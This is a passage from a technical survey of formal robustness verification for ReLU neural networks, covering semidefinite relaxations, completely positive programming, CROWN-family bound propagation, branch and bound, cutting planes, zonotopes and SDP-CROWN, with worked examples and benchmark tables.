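| Adversarial | 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 392 (20 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 916 | 911 (128 s) | 866 (21 s) | 797 (23 s) | 728 (8 s) |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156 s) | 187 (30 s) | 124 (253 s) | 37 (19 s) |

For the adversarially trained network, only 12 of the 1,000 images remained undecided at a radius of 1.0. The ℓ2 ball suits the SDP because a single quadratic constraint describes it. For ℓ∞ changes, the version without neuron bounds did no better than the best linear relaxation on a network trained with a linear relaxation.

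Chiu and Zhang also compared average bounds on networks with four, six and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons. The SDP with neuron bounds stayed tighter than the linear relaxation at nine layers, but the SDP without them was looser.

### A convex problem with no relaxation error

A better solver does not remove the relaxation's own error. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) shows that verification can be written as a convex problem without this error. The formulation represents a neuron with input x by two nonnegative numbers: its output, max(0, x), and the part that the ReLU cuts off, max(0, −x). Their difference is x, and their product is zero. Slack variables turn the remaining inequalities into equations.

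The formulation then requires the matrix to be completely positive, meaning it is a sum of terms $v_k v_k^\top$ in which every $v_k$ has only nonnegative entries. For each neuron, the products of the output and the cut-off part must sum to zero over all the $v_k$. Since none of these products can be negative, each must be zero, so every $v_k$ satisfies the ReLU constraint.

The equations that link the layers must also hold for each $v_k$ separately. Brown and colleagues ensure this by fixing the average of a quantity at $b$ and the average of its square at $b^2$. The variance is then zero, so the quantity equals $b$ every time. Each $v_k$ is therefore a real run of the network, up to scale. The matrix is a mixture of these runs, so its margin cannot be lower than the lowest margin among them.

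The problem is convex but still hard, because even checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. Brown and colleagues therefore also consider the doubly non-negative relaxation, which only requires the matrix to be PSD and to have no negative entries. This relaxation is an ordinary SDP with extra inequalities.

In the two-neuron example with ε = 1, the product of the two neurons' cut-off parts is −0.21 in the optimal matrix of the 2018 SDP, although neither part can be negative. The inequalities in the doubly non-negative relaxation rule this matrix out. The relaxation also implies the constraints that Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio added to the layer-wise SDP by multiplying bounds together, provided the bounds enter through slack variables in the same way.

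Brown and colleagues tested it on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, and it was often exact, while the 2018 SDP never was. Without either the condition on negative entries or neuron bounds to compensate, the relative error ranged from 243 to about 51,000. But the condition adds one inequality for every pair of values. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons has 2,000 values, an output and a cut-off part for each neuron, so it needs about 2 million inequalities before counting inputs and slack variables.

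### Two columns and a costly certificate

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) applies the low-rank factorization, with only two columns, to the doubly non-negative relaxation. On Brown and colleagues' type of network with ten hidden neurons, the result matched the exact minimum in 95% of cases. On other small random networks, the solver found the relaxation's optimum in 84 to 100% of cases, depending on width and depth. The networks in the depth tests had only four neurons per hidden layer.

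The 95% success rate has a geometric explanation. With two columns, every value becomes a vector in a plane, and the inequalities require all angles between these vectors to be at most 90 degrees. The vectors therefore fit into a single quadrant, and a rotation can make all their entries nonnegative. That makes the matrix completely positive, so by Brown and colleagues' theorem the two-column problem has the same minimum as the original verification problem. The 95% therefore measures how often a local search found the true minimum. In a separate result, the relaxation was exact in all but two instances.

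A local search still needs a certificate, which Chiu and Zhang's method can fail to provide. The many inequalities allow more than one valid set of multipliers, and the set the solver returns may give $S$ a negative eigenvalue even at the global optimum. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all valid sets for one that makes $S$ PSD. This search is itself an SDP as large as the doubly non-negative relaxation, so for now the factorization does not reduce the total computation needed for a proof.

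Zhang and colleagues solved this SDP with an interior-point method to validate their approach. They note that the search could stop at the first set that works. They ran a separate timing test on networks with $k$ hidden layers of $k$ neurons and a single allowed input. Solving the relaxation directly ran out of memory at $k = 11$, or 121 hidden neurons. The two-column problem took much less time than the direct solve as $k$ grew, but these timings do not include the certificate.

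### One SDP for all rival classes

Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine the separate SDPs for all rival classes into one. They give each rival class $j$ a variable $\beta_j$ that is 1 for the class with the highest score and 0 for the others, and minimize

$$f_y(x) - \sum_j \beta_j f_j(x).$$

The minimum is the smallest margin over all rivals. In the relaxation, the $\beta_j$ become extra rows of the matrix for the last two hidden layers. If bounds on the scores show that one rival always scores at least as high as another, the method leaves out the weaker one.

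Boyer and colleagues also prune stable neurons. Earlier SDP methods already removed the inactive ones. A stable active neuron's value is a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, so the neuron can be removed by substituting that sum wherever it appears. But the substitution creates products between values in distant layers, for which a layer-wise SDP has no matrix entries. Boyer and colleagues replace these products with linear upper and lower bounds, which keeps the matrices small but loosens the relaxation. When stable active neurons outnumbered unstable ones by more than 1.5 to 1, pruning the active neurons cut the combined SDP's solving time by over 60%.

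They compared their method with three older ones on a server with 64 processor cores. The table shows how many of the correctly classified images each method certified, and the average time per image for all classes together.

| Network | Boyer and colleagues | Layer-wise SDP with products of bounds | LayerSDP | 2018 SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9×100 | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (3,699 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) | no result (6,717 s, 30 images) |
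| MNIST, 9×200 | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (12,184 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) | no result (48,817 s, 30 images) |
| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | no result (92,776 s, one image) | no result (72,136 s, one image) | solver failed |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the combined SDP was about 34 times as fast as LayerSDP, though Boyer and colleagues timed LayerSDP on only one image. On MNIST, which has ten classes, LayerSDP was 6 to 11 times as fast and also certified more images on the 9×100 network. Boyer and colleagues attribute the combined SDP's weak result on that network partly to pruning.

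Verifying 121 of 139 images on CIFAR-100 is a modest result. The network classified only those 139 of 1,000 images correctly, so its verified accuracy is 12%. The radius was also only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The two layer-wise methods certified equally many images on both MNIST networks. This is surprising because Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio had doubled verified accuracy on a network of the same shape by adding products of bounds. However, Boyer and colleagues trained their own versions of the networks and added only 10% of the products when they ran the older method, so the experiments are not directly comparable.

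### Splitting cases with SDP bounds

Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio combine branch and bound with a tighter version of LayerSDP. They show that the quadratic expression in each ReLU equation has at most one negative eigenvalue, so each neuron's relaxation error comes from a single direction. Let $t$ be the combination of the neuron's output and the previous layer's values in that direction, and let $s$ be the matrix entry that stands for $t^2$. If $s = t^2$ for every neuron, the relaxation is exact.

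The PSD condition already ensures that $s \ge t^2$. For $t$ between $l$ and $u$, Lan and colleagues add the upper limit

$$s \;\le\; (l + u)\,t - lu,$$

which is the straight line joining the ends of the parabola. If $t$ lies between −1 and 2, the line is at most 2.25 above the parabola. Splitting the range in the middle reduces this to 0.56 in each half. The method splits where the mismatch is largest and solves a new SDP for each half.

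The table compares it with LayerSDP on 100 images per network, giving verified accuracy and the solver's time per image.

| Network | PGD upper bound | SDP branch and bound | LayerSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 | 94% | 92% (2,161 s) | 91% (2,036 s) |
| MNIST, one layer of 500, trained with a linear relaxation | 80% | 80% (284 s) | 80% (260 s) |
| MNIST, one layer of 500, trained with a gradient bound | 84% | 84% (6,800 s) | 84% (6,643 s) |
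| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 91% | 80% (1,379 s) | 75% (1,034 s) |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 | 86% | 47% (625 s) | 35% (446 s) |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 200 | 96% | 93% (3,875 s) | 92% (3,180 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 2 layers of 20 | 20% | 18% (5,315 s) | 17% (3,663 s) |

β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound with linear bounds that take much less computation, verified 69% of the images for the network with eight hidden layers. The SDP version of branch and bound took at most 45% longer than LayerSDP on average, although every split adds two SDPs. Most problems therefore cannot have involved many splits, and closing most of the remaining gap on the deep network would have required a longer search or better bounds.

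### The size these methods can reach

Dathathri and colleagues' convolutional networks are the largest in these experiments. On networks with about 10,000 neurons in three hidden layers, the first-order solver verified 92% of the MNIST images that survived PGD at a radius of 0.1, and 75% of the surviving CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. On networks with about 20,000 neurons, it verified only half of the surviving CIFAR-10 images, unless training had used a larger radius. In preliminary tests on still larger networks, the gap between the share of images that survived PGD and the share the solver verified kept growing.

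Depth lowers the limit further. A network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons each has only 800 hidden neurons, yet SDP branch and bound left almost half of the surviving images undecided. The doubly non-negative relaxation might be tight enough for such networks, but Zhang and colleagues have certified it only on much smaller ones with random weights.

Faster hardware would shorten solving time. For example, a GPU ten times as fast as the P100 would cut 3 hours to 18 minutes. Boyer and colleagues, who used a standard solver on ordinary processors, consider GPU solvers for low-rank SDPs promising, but a low-rank solution still needs a dual certificate. Dathathri and colleagues' solver already fits networks of 20,000 neurons into memory, so further progress at that size depends, as they acknowledge, on a tighter formulation or better optimization.

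## How do the competing verifiers work?

A semidefinite verifier takes minutes or hours to compute one tight bound. Its main competitors start with a much looser bound that takes a fraction of a second. If this bound is inconclusive, they split the problem into cases, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, and bound each one separately. They usually compute the bounds with CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

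### A bound from one backward pass

Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output, which is the lead of the correct class:

$$a_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad a_2 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2), \qquad f = 1.75 + 2a_1 - a_2.$$

The smallest possible lead is 0.75, at the input (1, −1), so the network is robust. To prove this, CROWN first finds the range of each neuron's input. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between −2 and 2, and $2x_1 + x_2$ lies between −3 and 3, so both neurons are unstable.

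CROWN then replaces each ReLU with a straight line. The lead is lowest when $a_1$ is small and $a_2$ is large, so the method needs a line below $a_1$ and a line above $a_2$:

$$a_1 \ge \alpha\,(x_1 + x_2), \qquad a_2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}(2x_1 + x_2 + 3).$$

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1, because all these lines stay below the ReLU. Substituting both lines into the output gives

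$$f \;\ge\; 0.25 + (2\alpha - 1)\,x_1 + (2\alpha - 0.5)\,x_2.$$

A linear function is easy to minimize over a box. Each input goes to whichever end of its range lowers the value, so

$$f \;\ge\; 0.25 - |2\alpha - 1| - |2\alpha - 0.5|.$$

For an ℓ2 ball, one subtracts the Euclidean length of the coefficients times the radius instead.

In a deeper network, replacing the last hidden layer's activations with lines leaves a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it. CROWN collects the coefficients, uses the sign of each to choose between an upper and a lower line, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. It finds the range of each hidden neuron the same way, treating the neuron's input as the output of a shorter network. The method also works for tanh and sigmoid, since they too fit between two lines.

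### Choosing the slopes

Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if the neuron's range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU, but it doesn't account for how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. In the example, the rule gives α = 1 and a bound of −2.25. The bound would be −1.25 with α = 0 and −0.25 with any α between 0.25 and 0.5.

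α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent, much as one trains a network. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point without losing soundness.

If the neuron ranges are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the triangle's linear program, which is −0.25 in the example. α-CROWN can do better than such a linear program because it also adjusts the slopes in early layers to tighten the ranges of later neurons. A linear program has to take the ranges as given, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear.

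### Splitting a neuron and enforcing the split

Even the best slopes leave the example unproved, so the verifier splits $a_1$ into its two cases. In the inactive case, $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ and $a_1 = 0$, which leaves

$$f \;\ge\; 0.25 - x_1 - 0.5\,x_2.$$

The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole box is −1.25, at (1, 1). But $x_1 + x_2$ is 2 there, so this input does not belong to the case. CROWN cannot account for this.

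β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Beta-CROWN*, adds a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. In the inactive case, $\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ is never positive, so adding it to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid:

$$f \;\ge\; 0.25 + (\beta - 1)\,x_1 + (\beta - 0.5)\,x_2.$$

Any β between 0.5 and 1 raises the bound to −0.25. The split also narrows the range of the other neuron. Since $2x_1 + x_2$ equals $x_1$ plus a number that is at most zero, its upper limit falls from 3 to 1. The neuron's upper line drops to $(2x_1 + x_2 + 3)/4$, and any β between 0.25 and 0.5 then gives a bound of 0.75, which is exact. β-CROWN finds these narrower ranges with additional multipliers and can optimize all the multipliers together with the slopes.

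The active case works the same way. Here $2x_1 + x_2$ is at least −1, and the bound is 0.25. The bound is positive in both cases, so the network is robust.

### Branch and bound

One split is rarely enough on a real network. Branch and bound keeps a list of unsettled cases, splits another unstable neuron in each, and removes a case once its bound is positive. It stops when the list is empty or it finds an input that breaks the specification. If time runs out, the lowest bound among the remaining cases is still a valid bound on the margin.

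Once a case has no unstable neurons left, the network is affine on it and β-CROWN with optimal multipliers gives the exact minimum, so the method is complete. Xu and colleagues proved with a counterexample that CROWN without the multipliers is incomplete even after every neuron is split, because it cannot detect contradictory splits. Suppose one split requires $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ and another requires $x_1 + x_2 - 1 \ge 0$. No input satisfies both, but CROWN still returns a bound, which may be negative. Xu and colleagues therefore called a linear programming solver whenever their method could make no further progress. In β-CROWN, the two constraints add $\beta(x_1 + x_2) - \beta(x_1 + x_2 - 1) = \beta$ to the lower bound. Since β can grow without limit, so can the bound, which shows that the case contains no inputs and can be discarded.

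The choice of neuron to split affects the number of cases but not soundness. A common rule, BaBSR, uses the neuron ranges to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching takes the best few candidates from this rule, computes the bound each would produce, and picks the split with the best bound.

### Why this suits GPUs

A backward pass bounds one quantity by multiplying a row of coefficients by each layer's weights in turn. This takes about as many operations as running the network on one input. Finding the ranges of all hidden neurons takes far more operations, because each neuron needs its own pass. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give a total proportional to m²n³, compared with mn² for running the network once. Even so, they found a certified radius in 17 seconds on average for a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, using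 a single processor core.

All of this work consists of matrix multiplications, which GPUs and deep learning software are built for. The cases in branch and bound also share weights and differ only in their ranges, slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can process many of them at once. Xu and colleagues used batches of 200 to 400. Linear programming solvers are hard to parallelize this way.

Wang and colleagues compared several versions of branch and bound on 100 problems for a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per problem:

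| Bounding method | Splitting rule | Average time | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| α-CROWN, with linear programming when stuck | BaBSR | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | Filtered smart branching | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same splitting rule, linear programming on CPUs handled about 0.4 branches per second, while β-CROWN on a GPU handled more than 2,000. Much of β-CROWN's strength comes from this speed.

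### The limit for methods that relax each neuron separately

Without splitting, bound propagation is limited by the convex relaxation barrier. Salman and colleagues proved that the same optimum limits every method that relaxes each ReLU as a function of its single input. Methods that use multipliers on the original problem reach the same optimum, so switching to the dual does not help. α-CROWN can beat a linear program built on rough ranges for the ReLU inputs, but not one in which every range is the tightest the triangle relaxation can give.

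Salman and colleagues computed this optimum for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. At a radius of 0.1 on an adversarially trained network, a fast method with fixed slopes verified 29% of the test images and the optimum verified 38%. An exact mixed-integer solver, with an hour per image, verified 66%. On a network trained with a linear relaxation, the three figures were 82%, 83% and 86%, so the barrier matters much less when a network is trained for this kind of proof.

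One cause they name is that the relaxation gives each neuron its own range and ignores how the neurons in a layer vary together. The triangles therefore allow a sum of 3 for the earlier pair max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), whose true maximum is 2 for inputs between −1 and 1. Splitting gets around the barrier, but the number of cases can double with each split. Several other methods try to tighten the bound before or during splitting.

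### Using a neuron's inputs separately

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but treats it as a function of all the values that feed into it, where the triangle uses only their weighted sum. For max(0, x₁ + x₂) with inputs between −1 and 1, this adds the constraints

$$a \le 1 + x_1, \qquad a \le 1 + x_2.$$

In the earlier one-neuron network, whose lead was $1.5 + x_1 - a$, the first constraint gives the true margin of 0.5, while the triangle gave −0.5 and the SDP about 0.09. The number of such constraints can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method adds only those that the current solution violates. On standard benchmark networks, its fast version did better than any method restricted by the barrier could.

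### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations use constraints that contain more than one ReLU. For a neuron with input $h$ between −2 and 2, the quantity $a - h/2$ equals |h|/2, which is at most 1. For the pair above, the triangles therefore limit the sum of these two quantities to 2. But

$$\tfrac{1}{2}|x_1 + x_2| + \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1 - x_2| = \max(|x_1|, |x_2|) \le 1.$$

With this joint limit, $a_1 + a_2$ is at most $1 + x_1$, so the bound drops from 3 to the true maximum of 2.

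PRIMA applies constraints of this kind throughout a network. Wang and colleagues compared it with plain CROWN and β-CROWN on 1,000 images per network. The table shows verified accuracy under ℓ∞ changes and average time per image.

| Network | PGD upper bound | CROWN | PRIMA | β-CROWN with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×100 | 84.2% | 16.0% (0.7 s) | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) |
| MNIST, 8×100 | 82.0% | 18.2% (1.4 s) | 42.8% (301 s) | 62.0% (103 s) |
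| MNIST, 8×200 | 91.1% | 25.9% (5.6 s) | 62.4% (395 s) | 73.5% (95 s) |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 73.2% | 15.8% (3 s) | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 55.0% | 42.1% (43 s) | 48.3% (176 s) | 51.6% (15 s) |

PRIMA verified far more than CROWN, but splitting with weaker bounds verified even more in less time. The deep, narrow networks remained hard for all three methods.

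*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, by Shmuel and Katz (2026), reduces computation by building joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. The method scores the unstable neurons with a rule adapted from branch and bound and picks the highest-scoring ones from a single layer. To find a joint limit like the 1 above, it bounds the expression for every combination of active and inactive neurons and keeps the weakest bound. The groups stay small because the number of sign combinations to constrain grows from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

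Shmuel and Katz added this step to Marabou, a verifier based on logic solving, and ran it once before the search. With almost four hours per query, Marabou solved 301 of 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks, compared with 202 without the step and 94 with joint constraints for nearly all neurons. The largest gain, from 33 to 98 of 100 queries, was on a network with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs. These networks are small, and the comparison did not include α,β-CROWN or any other GPU verifier.

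### Cutting planes

Cutting planes come from integer programming. A mixed-integer formulation gives each unstable neuron a variable $p$ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\,p, \qquad a \le z - l\,(1 - p).$$

If $p$ can take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints allow exactly the triangle. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that excludes some fractional solutions but no possible counterexamples.

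GCP-CROWN takes such inequalities from a mixed-integer solver and brings them into bound propagation with a multiplier for each, as β-CROWN does for splits. BICCOS derives them from branch and bound itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. Any counterexample must then differ from this pattern somewhere, so

$$p_1 + p_2 + (1 - p_3) \le 2.$$

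This inequality also holds in branches that have split other neurons first, where it can save the verifier from repeating work. If two of the three splits are enough for the proof, the verifier can shorten the inequality so that it excludes more combinations of splits.

The gain depends on the type of perturbation. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared BICCOS with β-CROWN on 14 networks under ℓ2 perturbations, and BICCOS verified at most 1.5 percentage points more. They excluded GCP-CROWN because its procedure does not produce suitable cuts for ℓ2 balls. Both methods were built mainly for ℓ∞ problems, so this comparison provides little evidence of their value on those problems.

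### Clipping the input region

Bound propagation produces a linear function of the inputs, but the verifier normally keeps only its minimum. Clip-and-Verify (2025) uses the whole function to shrink the region that it still has to search. In the example with a lead of $1.75 + 2a_1 - a_2$, a slope of α = 0.25 gives

$$f \;\ge\; 0.25 - 0.5\,x_1.$$

The lead can be zero or negative only if $x_1$ is at least 0.5, so the verifier can discard the rest of the box. On the remaining part, $2x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so $a_2$ is stable. A new pass with α = 0.5 gives $f \ge 1.75 - x_1 \ge 0.75$. This proves that the network is robust without any splits.

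Clipping also works inside each case of branch and bound. In a description of the tool written for Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN's developers report that clipping cut problem size and running time by over 50% when they verified neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a control system is stable. Such problems usually have few inputs. In an image with thousands of pixels, one linear inequality seldom narrows the range of any pixel by much, so the benefit there has to come mainly from tighter neuron ranges.

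### Keeping the shape of the input ball

For ℓ2 changes, a box around each layer's values is a poor approximation. Suppose the two inputs of the example lie in a disc of radius 1. The pair $(x_1 + x_2,\; 2x_1 + x_2)$ then fills a thin, tilted ellipse. The difference between its two entries is $x_1$, so it never exceeds 1, but the smallest box around the ellipse allows a difference of 3.65. SDP-CROWN adds an ellipse whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, which reduces that bound only to about 3.6.

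Affine-image propagation, the method of Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, keeps the tilted ellipse by representing the values as a linear image of a ball. Using this representation exactly would require a large, dense PSD constraint at every step. The method instead uses a simpler sufficient condition, based on the fact that no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix exceeds its largest row sum of absolute values. Rescaling the rows and columns tightens this estimate, and the verifier optimizes the scaling along with the lines. In a convolutional layer, two input values interact only if they appear in the same window, so most entries of the matrix are zero and a GPU can compute the row sums quickly.

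The table shows verified accuracy under ℓ2 changes on the five networks whose training did not limit their Lipschitz constant:

| Network and radius | PGD upper bound | Affine images with splitting | Affine images alone | β-CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 98% | 86.5% | 69% | 29.5% | 3% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
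| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 61.5% | 51.5% | 24% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 63.5% | 49% | 39.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at a larger radius, 32/255 | 53% | 42% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% |

The gain over the best earlier method on each network, usually SDP-CROWN, is 17 to 57.5 percentage points without splitting and 27 to 63.5 with it. The last two networks come from Dathathri and colleagues and have about 10,000 neurons. Verification took at most 50 seconds per image on average. Splitting depends heavily on the underlying bound, and β-CROWN scored low because 150 seconds of splitting could not make up for the loose boxes at these radii.

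### Mixed-integer and SMT solvers

Mixed-integer solvers work directly with the variables $p$. They solve the problem with $p$ allowed to take fractional values, add cuts, and branch on the variables that are not yet 0 or 1. General-purpose solvers have been refined for decades, but they rely on linear programming and so examine far fewer cases per second than β-CROWN.

Mixed-integer solvers still work well when there are few unstable neurons. Salman and colleagues found that the solver finished within an hour per image on networks trained with a linear relaxation, but often ran out of time on networks with ordinary or adversarial training. α,β-CROWN itself uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks. In the comparison with PRIMA, Wang and colleagues spent most of the time budget for the fully connected networks using such a solver to tighten neuron ranges before any splitting began.

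SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. The logical part chooses which neurons are active, and the arithmetic part checks whether any input fits that choice. If none does, the solver records a clause that forbids the combination, much like the inequalities in BICCOS. Reluplex was an early verifier of this type, and Marabou and NeuralSAT are current ones. Li and colleagues' survey lists MNIST as the largest dataset SMT verifiers had reached. NeuralSAT has since come much closer to the other verifiers by replacing the slow arithmetic with fast bounds on a GPU, and it placed second in the 2025 competition. The logical approach remains useful for specifications with many "and" and "or" conditions, and for small networks with unusual activation functions, such as the sign and maximum functions in Shmuel and Katz's tests.

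### Zonotopes

Abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification, pushes a whole set of values forward through the network. The set is often a zonotope, which describes every value as a fixed number plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. With unknowns $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the two inputs, the neuron inputs in the example are $e_1 + e_2$ and $2e_1 + e_2$, so the description keeps track of what they have in common. Each unstable ReLU then adds one new unknown for its relaxation error:

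$$a_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2) + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e_3, \qquad a_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2e_1 + e_2) + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}e_4.$$

The lead becomes $2 + 0.5e_2 + e_3 - 0.75e_4$, which is at least −0.25. This equals α-CROWN's best bound here, but zonotopes are generally looser. They correspond to a lower line with the same slope as the upper one, and in this example that slope, ½, happens to be among the best choices for α.

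One forward pass gives the ranges of all neurons and describes every possible output. This is useful when a network controls a physical system, because the output set can be used directly as input to a model of the system's next step. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes for such control loops. PyRAT, from the French research organization CEA, combines zonotopes with splitting, and for small problems it splits the input ranges instead of the neurons. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so input splitting works for controllers with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, but not for images.

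## Can semidefinite bounds be built into a faster verifier?

SDP-CROWN, from Chiu and colleagues, puts a semidefinite bound inside bound propagation. It keeps CROWN's backward pass, which replaces each ReLU with a straight line, and uses a very small SDP to compute how far each line must shift to stay valid. The method is designed for ℓ2 perturbations, where ordinary bound propagation does badly.

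### Why bound propagation is loose for ℓ2 balls

α-CROWN needs a range for every neuron before it can draw its lines, and the points that satisfy all the ranges at once form a box. If the true set is an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ in n dimensions, the corners of the box lie √n times as far from the center as the surface of the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 input values, this factor is 55. The last step of the backward pass does use the ball itself, but by then the lines already allow for the corners.

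Chiu and colleagues illustrate this with the function −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) on a disc of radius 1 around zero. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line for each ReLU is (x + 1)/2, and

$$-\max(0,x_1) - \max(0,x_2) \;\ge\; -\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - 1.$$

On the disc, the terms in $x_1$ and $x_2$ sum to at least −0.71, so adding the constant −1 gives a bound of −1.71. The true minimum is −√2, or about −1.41, at the point (0.71, 0.71). The constant has to be −1 only because the inequality must hold at the corner (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. If the inequality has to hold only on the disc, the constant can rise to −0.71 with the same slopes, and the bound becomes exact at −1.41.

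### One extra number per layer

In a general layer, let $c$ hold the coefficients of the ReLU outputs in the backward pass, and let $g$ hold the slopes that α-CROWN has chosen. The layer's inputs lie in a ball with center $\hat x$ and radius ρ. Chiu and colleagues prove that for every λ > 0 and every $x$ in the ball,

$$c^\top \max(0,x) \;\ge\; g^\top x - \tfrac12\Big(\lambda\big(\rho^2 - \|\hat x\|^2\big) + \tfrac1\lambda \sum_i \varphi_i^2\Big),$$

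$$\varphi_i = \min\big(c_i - g_i - \lambda \hat x_i,\;\; g_i + \lambda \hat x_i,\;\; 0\big).$$

The number λ is the only new unknown, whereas a full SDP has about n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune λ and the slopes together by gradient ascent. In the disc example, both $\varphi_i$ are −½ and the constant is −½(λ + 0.5/λ), which reaches its maximum of −0.71 at λ = 0.71.

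To derive the formula, Chiu and colleagues split each ReLU input into its positive part $u$ and its cut-off part $v$, as Brown and colleagues did. Each neuron then gets its own small PSD constraint,

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & u & v \\ u & U & 0 \\ v & 0 & V \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

where $U$ and $V$ stand for the squares of $u$ and $v$, and the zeros stand for their product. Because of these zeros, chordal decomposition splits the matrix into two 2 × 2 matrices. Only the ball constraint connects the neurons, and λ is its multiplier in the dual problem. A 2 × 2 matrix is PSD exactly when its diagonal entries and its determinant are nonnegative, so one can solve the dual by hand for everything except λ.

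A direct check gives the same formula. Inside the ball, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\|x-\hat x\|^2 - \rho^2)$ is never positive, so adding it to $c^\top\max(0,x) - g^\top x$ cannot raise the value. The sum separates into one term per neuron, and each term is two pieces of parabola that meet at $x_i = 0$. Apart from a constant, the lowest value of term $i$ is $-\varphi_i^2/(2\lambda)$.

### How far the √n result reaches

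Chiu and colleagues prove that, for a ball centered on zero, the constant is the best possible for the given slopes and up to √n times smaller in magnitude than the box-based one. The whole bound improves by less. For the negative of the sum of 784 ReLUs on a ball of radius 1, the constant shrinks 28-fold, from −392 to −14, but the bound shrinks only 14.5-fold, from −406 to −28. If only one neuron has a negative coefficient, the constant does not improve.

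There is no such guarantee when the center is away from zero. Moving the disc's center to (0.5, 0.5) changes the true minimum to −2.414. The box-based bound is −2.561 and SDP-CROWN gives −2.436, which is closer but no longer exact. The basic formula can even be looser than the box-based bound. For a single neuron with an input between −0.5 and 1.5, the ball and the box are the same interval, yet SDP-CROWN's constant is −0.4375 and the box's is −0.375. The paper's extension fixes this by adding the upper edge of the triangle relaxation as a constraint. It needs one more multiplier per neuron, and with the best multipliers it is never looser than the box-based bound.

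### Carrying the ball through the network

Every layer needs a ball of its own. A ReLU never moves two points farther apart, so the radius grows at most by the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. The center of each ball is the value that the network computes for the unperturbed image. (The published formula for the centers leaves out the ReLUs, which is harmless in the paper's example but wrong in general.)

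That example has two inputs in a disc of radius 1 around (1, 1). The first layer only swaps them, and the second computes $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$. The output is minus the sum of the two ReLUs, which equals −|x₁ − x₂| and cannot fall below −√2. Bound propagation gives each difference a range from −2 to 2 and the output a lower bound of −2. The second weight matrix stretches vectors by at most a factor of 2, so SDP-CROWN puts the two differences in a disc of radius 2 around zero and again gets the exact bound of −√2.

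Propagating the ball this way takes little computation, but it doesn't account for direction. If a layer stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks all the others, the ball still grows tenfold in every direction.

### Results on nine networks

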